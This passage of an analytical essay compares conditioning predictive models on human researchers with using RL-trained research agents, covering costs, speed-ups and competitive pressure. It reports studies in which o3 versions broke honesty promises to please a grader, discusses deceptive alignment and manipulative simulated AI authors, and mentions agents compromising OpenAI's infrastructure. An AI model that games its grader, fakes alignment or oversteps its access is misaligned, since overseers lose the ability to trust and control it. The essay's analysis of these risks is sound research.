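where E is the average over outputs drawn from π. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible model has a simple form. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes it with β included:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, take the logarithm and solve for the reward, which gives r(x) = β × [log π*(x) − log π₀(x) + log Z]. Substituting this into J leaves

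J(π) = −β × KL(π ‖ π*) + β × log Z

The last term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so J is highest when π equals π*.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of an explanation by how well it accounts for the evidence. Here the pre-trained model supplies the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) corresponds to how well the explanation accounts for the evidence. For example, suppose a model writes a correct proof 10% of the time, and a proof earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

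| Penalty strength (β) | Correct proofs after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% |

As β approaches zero, the result approaches ordinary conditioning on the proof being correct. Training also preserves the relative probabilities of correct proofs, so if one was twice as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards.

A reward can specify a property of the output, such as "a proof that passes the checker", whereas a prompt can only give the model particular text to continue. Hubinger and colleagues saw this as an advantage of rewards. They suggested having people estimate the probability that an output has the desired property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which makes the match with Bayes' rule exact when β is 1. They also suggested limiting the range of rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.5,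 training can change the odds between any two outputs by a factor of at most e², or about 7.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same result for an agent's whole sequence of actions and observations, so it isn't limited to short texts. In principle, then, an agent could be a predictor conditioned on success, and the choice between predicting people and training an agent would be less stark than it seems.

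But reinforcement learning would still not be safe, because it would carry simulation risk like any other condition. If, before training, half of a model's excellent papers come from a manipulative AI, then rewarding excellence will produce more excellent papers, and half of them will still come from the manipulative AI. AI authorship would become more common even if nobody rewarded it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this kind of side effect with a toy model. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany high quality also became more common. The trait became rarer when it tended to accompany poor quality, and didn't change when none of the available actions had it.

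A decision transformer would give the operator more control. It learns to predict the reward an output will get before producing the output, so the operator can ask for a particular level of reward. Hubinger and colleagues liked this because an operator could request the best work the model is capable of, but nothing beyond that. However, a careless operator could just as easily request a reward far above anything in the training data, which would condition the model on something extremely unlikely.

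### Where practice departs from the theory

Korbak and colleagues' result describes the end point of perfect training with a penalty. Real training stops earlier, and developers don't always use a penalty. Without one, the update has no limit, and training treats the reward as absolute truth. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that this wouldn't matter much. They cite an experiment in which using an explicit penalty gave no better true quality than stopping training at the same distance from the original model. Stopping early also keeps the model close to its starting point, although they don't think the proof covers early stopping.

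They also knew of one clear departure from the formula, called mode collapse. Models often settle on one way of earning reward and stop trying others that are just as good, whereas the formula keeps every good answer in proportion. Pre-training penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something a person wrote, so the model has to cover everything people might write. Reinforcement learning penalizes it for writing something that earns little reward, so it can safely repeat a few answers that earn high reward. Mode collapse might even make predictions of people safer, because pre-trained models spread some probability over text that no person would write. But it would make varied research harder to get from parallel runs.

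A deeper problem is that the formula describes what a model writes but not how the model produces it. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways reinforcement learning might turn a predictor into an agent. In the first, a developer rewards a model for being helpful, and the model may initially respond by predicting a helpful character. Further training could then remove the parts of the prediction that don't affect the reward and put the character's goal-directed reasoning directly in control of the output. The second depends on the size of the condition. A prompt supplies the condition, but with reinforcement learning the model has to store it in its weights. A complicated condition might take more capacity to store than a simple agent that works out for itself what will be rewarded, so training might produce the agent instead.

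A developer could resist this by mixing pre-training text into the later training, or by using a strong penalty, to keep the model a good general predictor. But a strong penalty also limits how much capability the training can add. In the 50-step example, the best model under the formula succeeds 36% of the time only if β is about 0.04 or lower, while a β of 0.2 was enough to make the easier proofs 94% correct. The rarer an ability is in the pre-trained model, the weaker the penalty has to be, and the less it protects the predictor.

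Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of o3 from different stages of one real training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

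| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended much more on what the grader supposedly wanted. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set other authorities against each other and left the grader out, little changed during training. The effect was also stronger in a model trained to cheat on tests, whose behaviour moved 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

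This doesn't prove that o3 had stopped being a predictor. A model that predicts a character who always pleases the grader would react to the documents the same way, because they change what pleases the grader. But no operator chose that character, and it is a poor substitute for a disinterested human researcher. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this ambiguity. A reward for helpfulness might select "a very helpful AI" or equally "an AI pretending to be helpful", and the training data can't distinguish them if both score well.

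Reinforcement learning may not have this effect in every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it is weak evidence against the o3 result.

Variety in training might explain some of the difference. The toy model in *Physics of RL* compares reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without such reasoning. A habit may help in only one kind of task, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly all of them. So with enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it is very rare at first, though the rarer it is, the more variety this requires. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI,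 Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help test explanations like this one.

If the toy model is right, developers' move toward more varied training is bad for the proposal. Epoch AI notes that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and coding. The training that produces the most general agents may therefore be the least likely to leave the model a predictor.

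### Writing and reasoning as a person would

A developer who avoids reinforcement learning keeps the predictor but accepts some inefficiencies, including effort spent on wording. Pre-training scores a model on every word, so the model has to estimate whether a researcher would write "large" or "substantial" and whether a comma would follow. These estimates don't help the research, and an agent can avoid them by picking any acceptable wording.

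Hubinger and colleagues thought that this handicap was small and would shrink. Wording is easier to predict than the substance of a paper, so as models improve, they should devote more of their added capacity to substance. An operator can also give a condition that makes the format and style clear, so the model has less to guess. This should add very little simulation risk if the style is common, because many human papers would fit it.

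Agents might also be better at directing their own attention, though a good predictor has to do this too. A model that predicts tomorrow's posts on the Alignment Forum can't work through everything in the world, so it has to concentrate on what affects the posts. This requires some goal-directed machinery inside the predictor, which creates a risk. For example, the model might search internally for a program that solves a problem, then find and run one that is itself misaligned. An aligned agent would have a reason to avoid this, but a pure predictor would not, as long as the prediction is accurate.

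Hubinger and colleagues considered written reasoning a much more serious problem. Working step by step makes it more likely that a predictive model is predicting a good reasoner. It also splits a hard prediction into easier ones, giving the model more computation to work with. The researchers expected this kind of reasoning to be necessary for any competitive use of a predictive model. But a model that predicts a person will divide a problem as a person would, and those steps may not be the best ones for the model. A mathematician might look for a shortcut to avoid checking 400 cases, while checking them all might be easier for a model. An inference that is obvious to the mathematician might also be hard for the model.

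They suggested two remedies, both of which add simulation risk:

- The operator could have the model predict people whose strengths and weaknesses resemble its own. But this makes the supposed person look more like an AI. If the model starts out 99% sure that the author is human, and the described working style is 20 times more common among AIs, its confidence falls to 83%.
- The operator could have the model predict a person who has been asked to divide the problem in a way that suits an AI. The author then remains clearly human, but the request implies that the author's world has AI in it. They thought this might be less dangerous than the first remedy, though it could cause similar problems.

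This handicap has become more important since 2023 because, according to Epoch AI, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning is in this area. Models have learned to use long outputs productively and to waste less of them. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Better base abilities probably explain some of this drop, but developers have also trained models to reason more concisely. A model that has to reproduce a human researcher's way of working can't make full use of such training.

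### The ceiling of what people could do

Even an ideal predictor of people can't safely produce work beyond human ability. Hubinger and colleagues set the limit at what any group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They acknowledged that the case for parity with agents fails mainly because of this limit, and that the method will stop working at some level of AI capability. They hoped the first models able to transform the world would still be below the limit.

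A predictive model can produce better work than existing people do, because a developer can condition it on more capable people or on better circumstances for the same people. Imitation learning, which trains a model to copy particular people, offers no reason to expect better work than theirs. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting one researcher who always slept well and is in a good mood. The gap between a researcher's best and worst days is large, so a long run of best days could be very productive, and none of it would be surprising enough to suggest an AI author.

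Predicting the best research humans could produce is much harder than predicting a series of good days' work. Getting five years of work from an ideal team requires either predicting five years into the future, which is very risky given current forecasts, or predicting an altered present that already contains that much research, which is improbable. The usable limit is therefore well below the theoretical one. An agent has no such limit and can keep improving after it surpasses the best human teams.

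### Can understandable conditions match training?

Hudson defended predictive models in a 2024 forum post, and a critic replied that the safety strategy was unlikely to beat ordinary training. The critic argued that conditioning is safer than reinforcement learning only if the operator understands exactly which condition the model has inferred from the prompt. An operator who tries many prompts and keeps whichever produces the best results lacks that understanding and is selecting for output that looks good, as reinforcement learning does.

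For example, suppose an operator tries 1,000 prompts. Ten of them cause the model to predict a manipulative AI, whose work always looks excellent. The other 990 cause it to predict people, whose work looks excellent 1% of the time. About 20 prompts will produce work that looks excellent, and half of those will be dangerous. Selecting a prompt for excellent-looking work, instead of at random, therefore raises the chance that it is dangerous from 1% to about 50%.

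Hubinger and colleagues recommend working through a short list of conditions from most to least likely, which reduces this problem. The operator chooses the list for reasons people can understand, but still has to compare outputs, and the method becomes more like trial and error as the list grows.

An operator who uses only conditions that people can understand gives up a great deal of optimisation. Reinforcement learning can adjust any of a model's billions of weights in whatever way raises the reward, even if nobody can describe the result. The critic thought it quite unlikely that understandable conditions would compete with that, and also doubted that people could tell what condition a prompt produces, even when its wording is clear. The experiments on ignoring later knowledge support the second doubt, since instructions to forget closed only about half of the gap in forecasting accuracy.

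Another objection was that a useful model probably needs to understand, at least to some extent, that it is an AI. For instance, it might need to account for its memory limits or its ability to run many copies of itself. The critic also worried that a model that is supposed to be predicting a person might detect that it is an AI and fall to the level of GPT-3.5, presumably because it had learned from a lot of text by AIs like GPT-3.5 and would predict similar writing from an AI author.

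As a partial answer, Hubinger and colleagues suggested describing the model's situation in the prompt and asking what a person would do in it, so that the predicted person takes the model's limits into account. They also noted that a model predicting a human assistant would claim to be human. To avoid this, the model could predict a person pretending to be an AI, or a second model could rewrite the answers. These fixes require stranger conditions, though, and if the model were really an agent, training it to claim to be human would train it to lie.

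In reply, Hudson mostly agreed with the critic about using conditioning to get useful information from the models of the time. But Hudson expected developers to build much more powerful models anyway, and thought that predictions of manipulated observations and self-fulfilling predictions would become serious problems with them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would also become riskier, because more capable models are more likely to behave well in training while pursuing other aims. Hudson wanted to solve the problems of powerful predictors whatever people used them for, and hoped that a solution would then make it possible to use them for safety. (The critic thought that waiting for larger models would add more danger than conditioning removed.)

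This is a reasonable case for research on predictive models, but making it means giving up the claim that conditioning could match the alternatives in 2024. That claim has since become harder to defend, because reinforcement learning has improved the long, reliable reasoning that is hardest to reproduce by conditioning on people. Hudson also pointed out that predictive models have other uses. For example, a person could propose a plan, have a model predict its outcome, and then judge that outcome. The model would only have to forecast better than people do, not predict years of research in an invented world.

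The critic did see some value in the underlying idea, because models might still generalise somewhat like conditioned predictors after reinforcement learning. Developers could adjust their training to take advantage of this. They could start by limiting the size of rewards and penalising the model for moving far from its pre-trained version, and they could test both measures without giving up agents.

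## How do speed and cost compare with AI agents that already do research?

Developers might accept a method that gets less out of a model if it were much cheaper or faster. Predicted research looks cheap at first. A person who thought aloud for a working year, at 200 words a minute for 2,000 hours, would say 24 million words, or about 32 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models in late 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). At that price, a predicted year of thought costs $1,280. A model writing 100 tokens a second would finish it in 3.7 days.

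A model priced at $25 per million tokens would bring the cost down to $800. Anthropic also sells a version of Fable 5.2 that runs 2.5 times faster for double the price. If the normal speed is 100 tokens a second, the faster version would write the year in a day and a half for $2,560. These prices are for trained assistants, but a purely predictive model of the same size should need about the same computation per token.

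AI companies already spend far more than this on agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. For roughly the same money, a developer could predict two years of someone thinking aloud.

### The cost of a usable year

Some runs will be worthless, so a fairer measure is the cost of each usable year. If p is the chance that a run is usable, it takes 1/p runs on average to get one, and the cost is

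tokens × price / p

Somebody also has to find out which runs are usable. If checking each run costs V, the total becomes

(tokens × price + V) / p

Suppose that checking a year of research takes an expert several weeks and costs $10,000.

| Chance that a run is usable (p) | Cost without checking | Cost with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,280 | $11,280 |
| 50% | $2,560 | $22,560 |
| 10% | $12,800 | $112,800 |
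| 4% | $32,000 | $282,000 |

The checking figure is invented, but if it is roughly right, the price of tokens hardly matters, because free tokens would reduce the total cost by only 11%.

The formula covers only failures that a checker would notice, so the operator still faces the simulation risk of any run that passes.

There is little evidence about p, but agents' success on tasks of different lengths is a rough guide. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Doubling the length multiplied the success rate by about 0.76. If each further doubling had the same effect, agents would complete a 2,000-hour task about 4% of the time. But if they had the same chance of failing in every hour, they would almost never complete it. We can't tell from the data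 which is closer. A predicted year also doesn't have to succeed as a single task, since one good month might be worth having.

### Colleagues, memory and experiments

A model can take in only so much text at once, so it would have to write the year in sessions and reread its notes at the start of each. If each session begins with 500,000 tokens of notes and produces 100,000 tokens, the year takes 320 sessions and 160 million tokens of reading. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so the reading adds $1,280 and doubles the bill. The year might still be incoherent, because the notes could leave out something that matters later, such as why the researcher ruled out an approach in March.

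Researchers also learn from their colleagues, so the model may need to predict a whole field. Predicting 500 people for five years, or 2,500 researcher-years, would cost $3.2 million in output. That is about what 270 researchers would use in a working week at OpenAI's median rate. The model could predict all 500 people in parallel, but it would have to keep them at the same point in time so that each could read what the others had written. At 100 tokens a second, the five years would take at least 18 days.

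Most thought is never written down, so a model has few examples of it to learn from. Hubinger and colleagues assume they can use arbitrary "cameras", including one pointed at an alignment researcher's desk, because a developer who can build such a camera can add its footage to the training data. Collecting enough footage would also cost money, and it would show only what the researcher wrote and did.

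Predictions have a speed advantage over agents when research requires experiments. If a training run takes three weeks, an agent has to wait three weeks for the result, while a predictive model only has to write down a predicted result. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even an agent that thought infinitely fast would finish only twice as quickly. Predictions don't have this limit, but they are less accurate than real results, and running the important experiments to check them brings back much of the waiting.

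### Predicting only the finished paper

An operator could skip predicting the year of thought and ask only for the paper. A 10,000-word paper is about 13,300 tokens, so it would cost 53 cents and take a little over two minutes. Predicting the thought behind it would cost 2,400 times as much. Most of the prompts from 2022 and 2023 use this paper-only approach.

A paper contains very little of the work that made it good. The human author may have reached the main result after months of failed attempts that the paper leaves out. A model predicting the paper does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. Papers usually state their main result in the abstract, so the model has to produce it within a few hundred tokens, before it has written down any reasoning. If the model can guess well enough, it may still get the result right. Otherwise it will write something that sounds like the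 result of such a paper and then fill the remaining pages with arguments for it.

Written reasoning would help, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that relying on it requires knowing what sort of reasoner the model is predicting at every step. Longer reasoning therefore gives the model more chances to shift from predicting a trustworthy author to predicting someone else.

A compromise would be to request the documents a careful group might keep, such as notebooks, failed proofs, drafts and referees' comments, followed by the paper. If these came to 1% of the year's thought, they would cost about $13 and take less than an hour to generate. Whether 1% is enough presumably depends on the problem.

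Jermyn hoped that longer predictions would come to need relatively less computing power. A commenter doubted that anybody could predict a thousand years of history before somebody built a dangerous AI. Jermyn wasn't confident either way, but replied that it might mostly take more computing power, because simulating twice as much history needs at most about twice as much, and a good model could use shortcuts to need less.

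For a request as long as Patient Research, predicting a single line of thought over 2,000 years would take about 20 years at 3.7 days per predicted year. If the computation grew only with the square root of the time predicted, it would take five and a half months.

Shortcuts exist for some predictions, but they are hardest to find for serial research, where long requests are most useful. An astronomer can work out where a planet will be in a century without following it day by day, and a model doesn't need to predict details of the researchers' lives that don't affect their work. If a model could predict the results of serial research without working through the steps, it might not need to imagine the researchers at all.

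### What agents deliver

In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Both rates had at least doubled by October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) cautions that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success still varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

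OpenAI's earlier report of the same name, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), gives more detail on the method. An AI classifier examined agents' sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

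Even a success rate below half can save time if checking is quick. Suppose that a task would take a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes v hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. The expected time with an agent is v + (1 − p)T, so delegating saves time whenever

v < pT

If an AI agent has a 46% success rate on a three-hour task, using it saves time only if checking its work takes less than about 83 minutes. The same rule applies to predicted research. If one in ten predicted years of work is good, an expert can spend up to 200 hours checking each one without losing time overall, provided the expert can recognise the good one.

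In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for each day of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the median spending by this average gives very roughly $420 per agent workday, so $1,280 would buy about three. To be the better purchase, a year of predicted human thought would have to be worth more than those three days of an agent's work, including the experiments the agent can run.

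OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But in interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped find important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In the September figures, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote.

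Agents also have costs not included in the price of tokens. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that training depended on and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. A developer who only generated text from a predictive model, without giving it tools, would avoid many such problems.

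### How much faster is research with agents?

Completing tasks doesn't necessarily make research faster. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

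METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This was a judgement rather than the result of a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks cover only well-specified tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

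Even so, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (She works at METR, but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capabilities depend on algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally:

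pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra guesses that the current speed-up would take about ten times the labour. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve times. Cotra compares the tenfold figure to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, however many it hired.

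Prediction is faster still by this crude measure, because a model that writes a year of thought in 3.7 days produces about 100 days of thought per real day. But the safe horizon limits how many years of thought an operator can use. The predicted research also takes place in a world without agents, where research is slower. If agents make research s times as fast, h years of AI-free research save only h/s years in the real world.

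| Speed-up from agents (s) | Time saved by 1 AI-free year | Time saved by 5 AI-free years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no agents) | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 4 months | 1.7 years |

Jermyn's five-year lead therefore shrinks to two and a half years if agents double the pace of research, and to less if they keep improving. After that, researchers with agents can carry on, but an operator who wants another five years of predicted research faces the problem of chaining predictions.

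The table applies to alignment only if agents speed up alignment research as much as they speed up capabilities research. They might not, because so much alignment work has no clear score. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives some direct evidence that agents help. Its agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A predictive model would be asked to imitate researchers like these, so the agents would be hard for it to match on problems like these.

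### Which of the agents' limits would bind predicted researchers too?

Agents do much worse when nobody can score the work automatically. The research organisation Epoch AI tested them on its own everyday tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The models came closest on an analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

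In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Some of this may come from how developers train agents. A model trained to finish tasks for a reward has little reason to start again. Human researchers often start again, so an accurate prediction of their notebooks would include second and third attempts. Predicting only the paper loses this benefit, because it is a single attempt.

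A pure predictor would probably share the other weaknesses. A model that can't tell which findings matter, or can't come up with original ideas, can't reliably predict a researcher who can. Agent training might have suppressed some of these abilities, in which case a pure predictor would still have them. Epoch's results can't show whether this happened, because all six models were finished products.

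Poor judgement of research quality is the most worrying of these limits. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between proposals in 92 pairs, all on AI safety, with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models haven't obviously improved. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two of them scored near chance and one below it.

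Matching the experts' labels means predicting what experts would prefer, which the proposal requires a predictive model to do constantly. Its imagined researchers choose which projects to start, its referees decide which papers to accept, and its readers decide what to build on. If the model predicts these choices little better than chance, ten years of imagined peer review will filter out very little bad work. A model might do better when it continues a realistic document than when somebody asks it to pick a winner, but this would need testing.

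Poor judgement also makes it harder to benefit from cheap predictions. Suppose one in ten predicted papers is good, and an operator generates two and keeps the one a judge prefers. The choice matters only if exactly one of them is good.

| Judge's accuracy when one paper is good and the other bad | Chance that the chosen paper is good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 77% | 15% |
| 100% | 19% |

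If the judge is as accurate as the best model in the original test, paying for a second paper raises the chance of a good one by only two percentage points. Epoch also found that models ranked their own output above better human work. An operator who uses a model to sort predicted papers might therefore favour those that sound least like a human researcher.

So people would have to do much of the judging, for agents and predictions alike. Judging can be a lot of work even in mathematics, where computers can check many proofs. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it.

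Checking a prediction probably takes more work than checking an agent's result. When an agent claims that a method reduces deception, a researcher can open the code and run it again. A predicted paper comes with no collected data and no code that anybody has run, so the checker has to run the experiment or judge the argument while allowing for the possibility that the author meant to mislead. An agent may also try to mislead, but its developer can at least inspect what it did.

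### A comparison that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested predicted human research against AI agents. The evidence so far comes from separate experiments on forecasting results, completing tasks and judging proposals, which often used different models.

A fair test would start from one pre-trained model. One group would condition it to predict human researchers, and another would train it as an agent. Both versions would answer the same open-ended questions, and experts would grade the answers without knowing which method produced them. The questions could come from alignment research published after the model's training data ended, so that graders could also compare the answers with the published findings.

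The result might depend on whether the two groups were given equal computing budgets or equal expert checking time. With $10,000 each for computing, the group using predictions could buy nearly eight predicted years of thought, and the group using agents could buy about 24 agent workdays. With 100 hours of expert checking each, the group using agents would have an advantage if code and experimental records are quicker to check than arguments. Neither comparison would measure simulation risk, because graders who could recognise a manipulative AI's work would already have solved much of the problem.

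## Would developers accept the loss of capability?

Developers will decide how to use a powerful model while competing with companies that have similar models, and they won't wait for a controlled test. They may therefore choose agents even if predictions would produce better alignment research.

### One model, two uses

Hudson expects very strong predictors and very strong agents to arrive together. If so, whoever first has a predictor capable of years of alignment research could deploy a powerful agent instead. Hudson thinks this may be the largest risk to the approach. Even if researchers solve the technical problems, a developer might use the predictor to speed up capabilities research or turn it into an agent.

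Hubinger and colleagues think turning a predictor into an agent might not require new research. A developer could train a model to choose actions by predicting their results and whether a person would approve of them. A tampered camera could fool the predicted person, but a developer in a hurry could ignore the problem. They therefore expect strong predictors to bring powerful agents closer. By the time a model can predict a full solution to alignment, there will be very little time left to use it.

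They also expect rivals to copy the leader's model, since few companies would spend heavily on a different design once one has worked. But rivals don't have the same reason to copy the leader's carefully chosen conditions, because trying a different condition costs almost nothing compared with training a model. A careful leader could therefore soon face competitors who have equally good predictors but prompt them carelessly.

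The same problem exists inside a company. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an employee who asks about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or looks up share prices for the year they plan to retire. If 1,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making such a request in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. Filters could block the obvious cases. Hubinger and colleagues consider this kind of coordination one of the largest difficulties with their approach, though they are optimistic about solving it.

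How much a leader loses by giving up agents depends on how much agents speed up research. Suppose they make it s times as fast, and the leader is L months ahead of a rival that also uses them. If the leader stops using agents, the rival catches up after

L × s / (s − 1) months

because the lead is worth L × s months of ordinary progress and the rival gains s − 1 of them each month.

| Speed-up from agents (s) | Time to lose a 3-month lead | Time to lose a 6-month lead |
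|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 9 months |

A leading developer could avoid most of this loss by using agents for everything except alignment research. But capabilities research would then move at the speed of agents while alignment research depended on predictions, so alignment could fall further behind.

### Waiting for GPT-8

The critic who replied to Hudson in 2024 argued that the capability loss was itself a safety problem. In the critic's example, a hypothetical GPT-6, used as fully as possible, could make safety research ten times faster. Careful conditioning gets less out of the same model, so a developer who insisted on it might have to wait for a hypothetical GPT-8 to get the same help. Developers would have to agree to leave GPT-6's abilities unused and then build a smarter model, which the critic thought would be much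 more dangerous.

Hudson agreed that larger models are riskier but expected developers to build them anyway. If so, the danger of GPT-8 isn't a disadvantage of conditioning, because a developer who uses GPT-6 agents will have to deal with GPT-8 too.

Whether waiting is safer then depends on three probabilities. Let a be the chance that relying on GPT-6 agents leads to catastrophe, and g the chance that GPT-8 does if the developer waits and conditions it carefully. Let g′ be the chance that GPT-8 leads to catastrophe after GPT-6 agents have helped with safety research. If rivals behave the same way in both cases, waiting is safer when

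1 − g > (1 − a)(1 − g′)

For example, let a be 10% and g be 20%. Using GPT-6 agents is safer if their research lowers the danger from GPT-8 to below about 11%. If it lowers the danger only to 15%, waiting is safer. So Hudson's reply answers an unfair objection to conditioning but doesn't show that anyone should wait. The choice depends on whether research by GPT-6 agents would prevent more danger than it creates, which depends on how far people can trust or check that research.

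Hudson thinks a predictor might be safer than its intelligence suggests. Some researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims during training so it can pursue its own later. Accurate prediction is a simple goal, so a model might learn it fully before it understands that it is in training. A developer can also score each prediction separately, which gives the model no reason to do badly on one to do better on a later one. Hudson thinks this makes deceptive alignment easier to avoid, but doesn't guarantee avoiding it. The argument applies only if GPT-8 remains a predictor, and a developer who gives up reinforcement learning to keep it that way loses capability and might have to wait for GPT-9.

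Waiting probably also makes conditioning itself more dangerous. GPT-8's training data would describe a world with stronger AI than GPT-6's did, so GPT-8 would probably assign a higher probability to a manipulative AI. If the prior probability of a world without such an AI fell from 99% to 95%, a condition with a 10% chance of arising in that world, and certain to arise otherwise, would return human work 66% of the time instead of 91%.

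The critic therefore seems right that a developer with useful agents shouldn't leave them idle in the hope of conditioning a larger model. The case for waiting would be stronger if people had good evidence that the agents were sabotaging their research.

### What developers have given up so far

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, has discussed alternative approaches with people inside the leading AI companies. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, he said these companies have the money to try a different approach but are so focused on staying competitive that they put all their attention into small improvements to the current one. Wiblin suggested that a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to a new method would fall behind its main competitor if the method failed, while a company that was already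 losing might find the gamble attractive. Bengio thought this was plausible, but neither named a company that might do it.

Developers have accepted some delays for safety, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning after July's security incident. In June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, two members of Congress write in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

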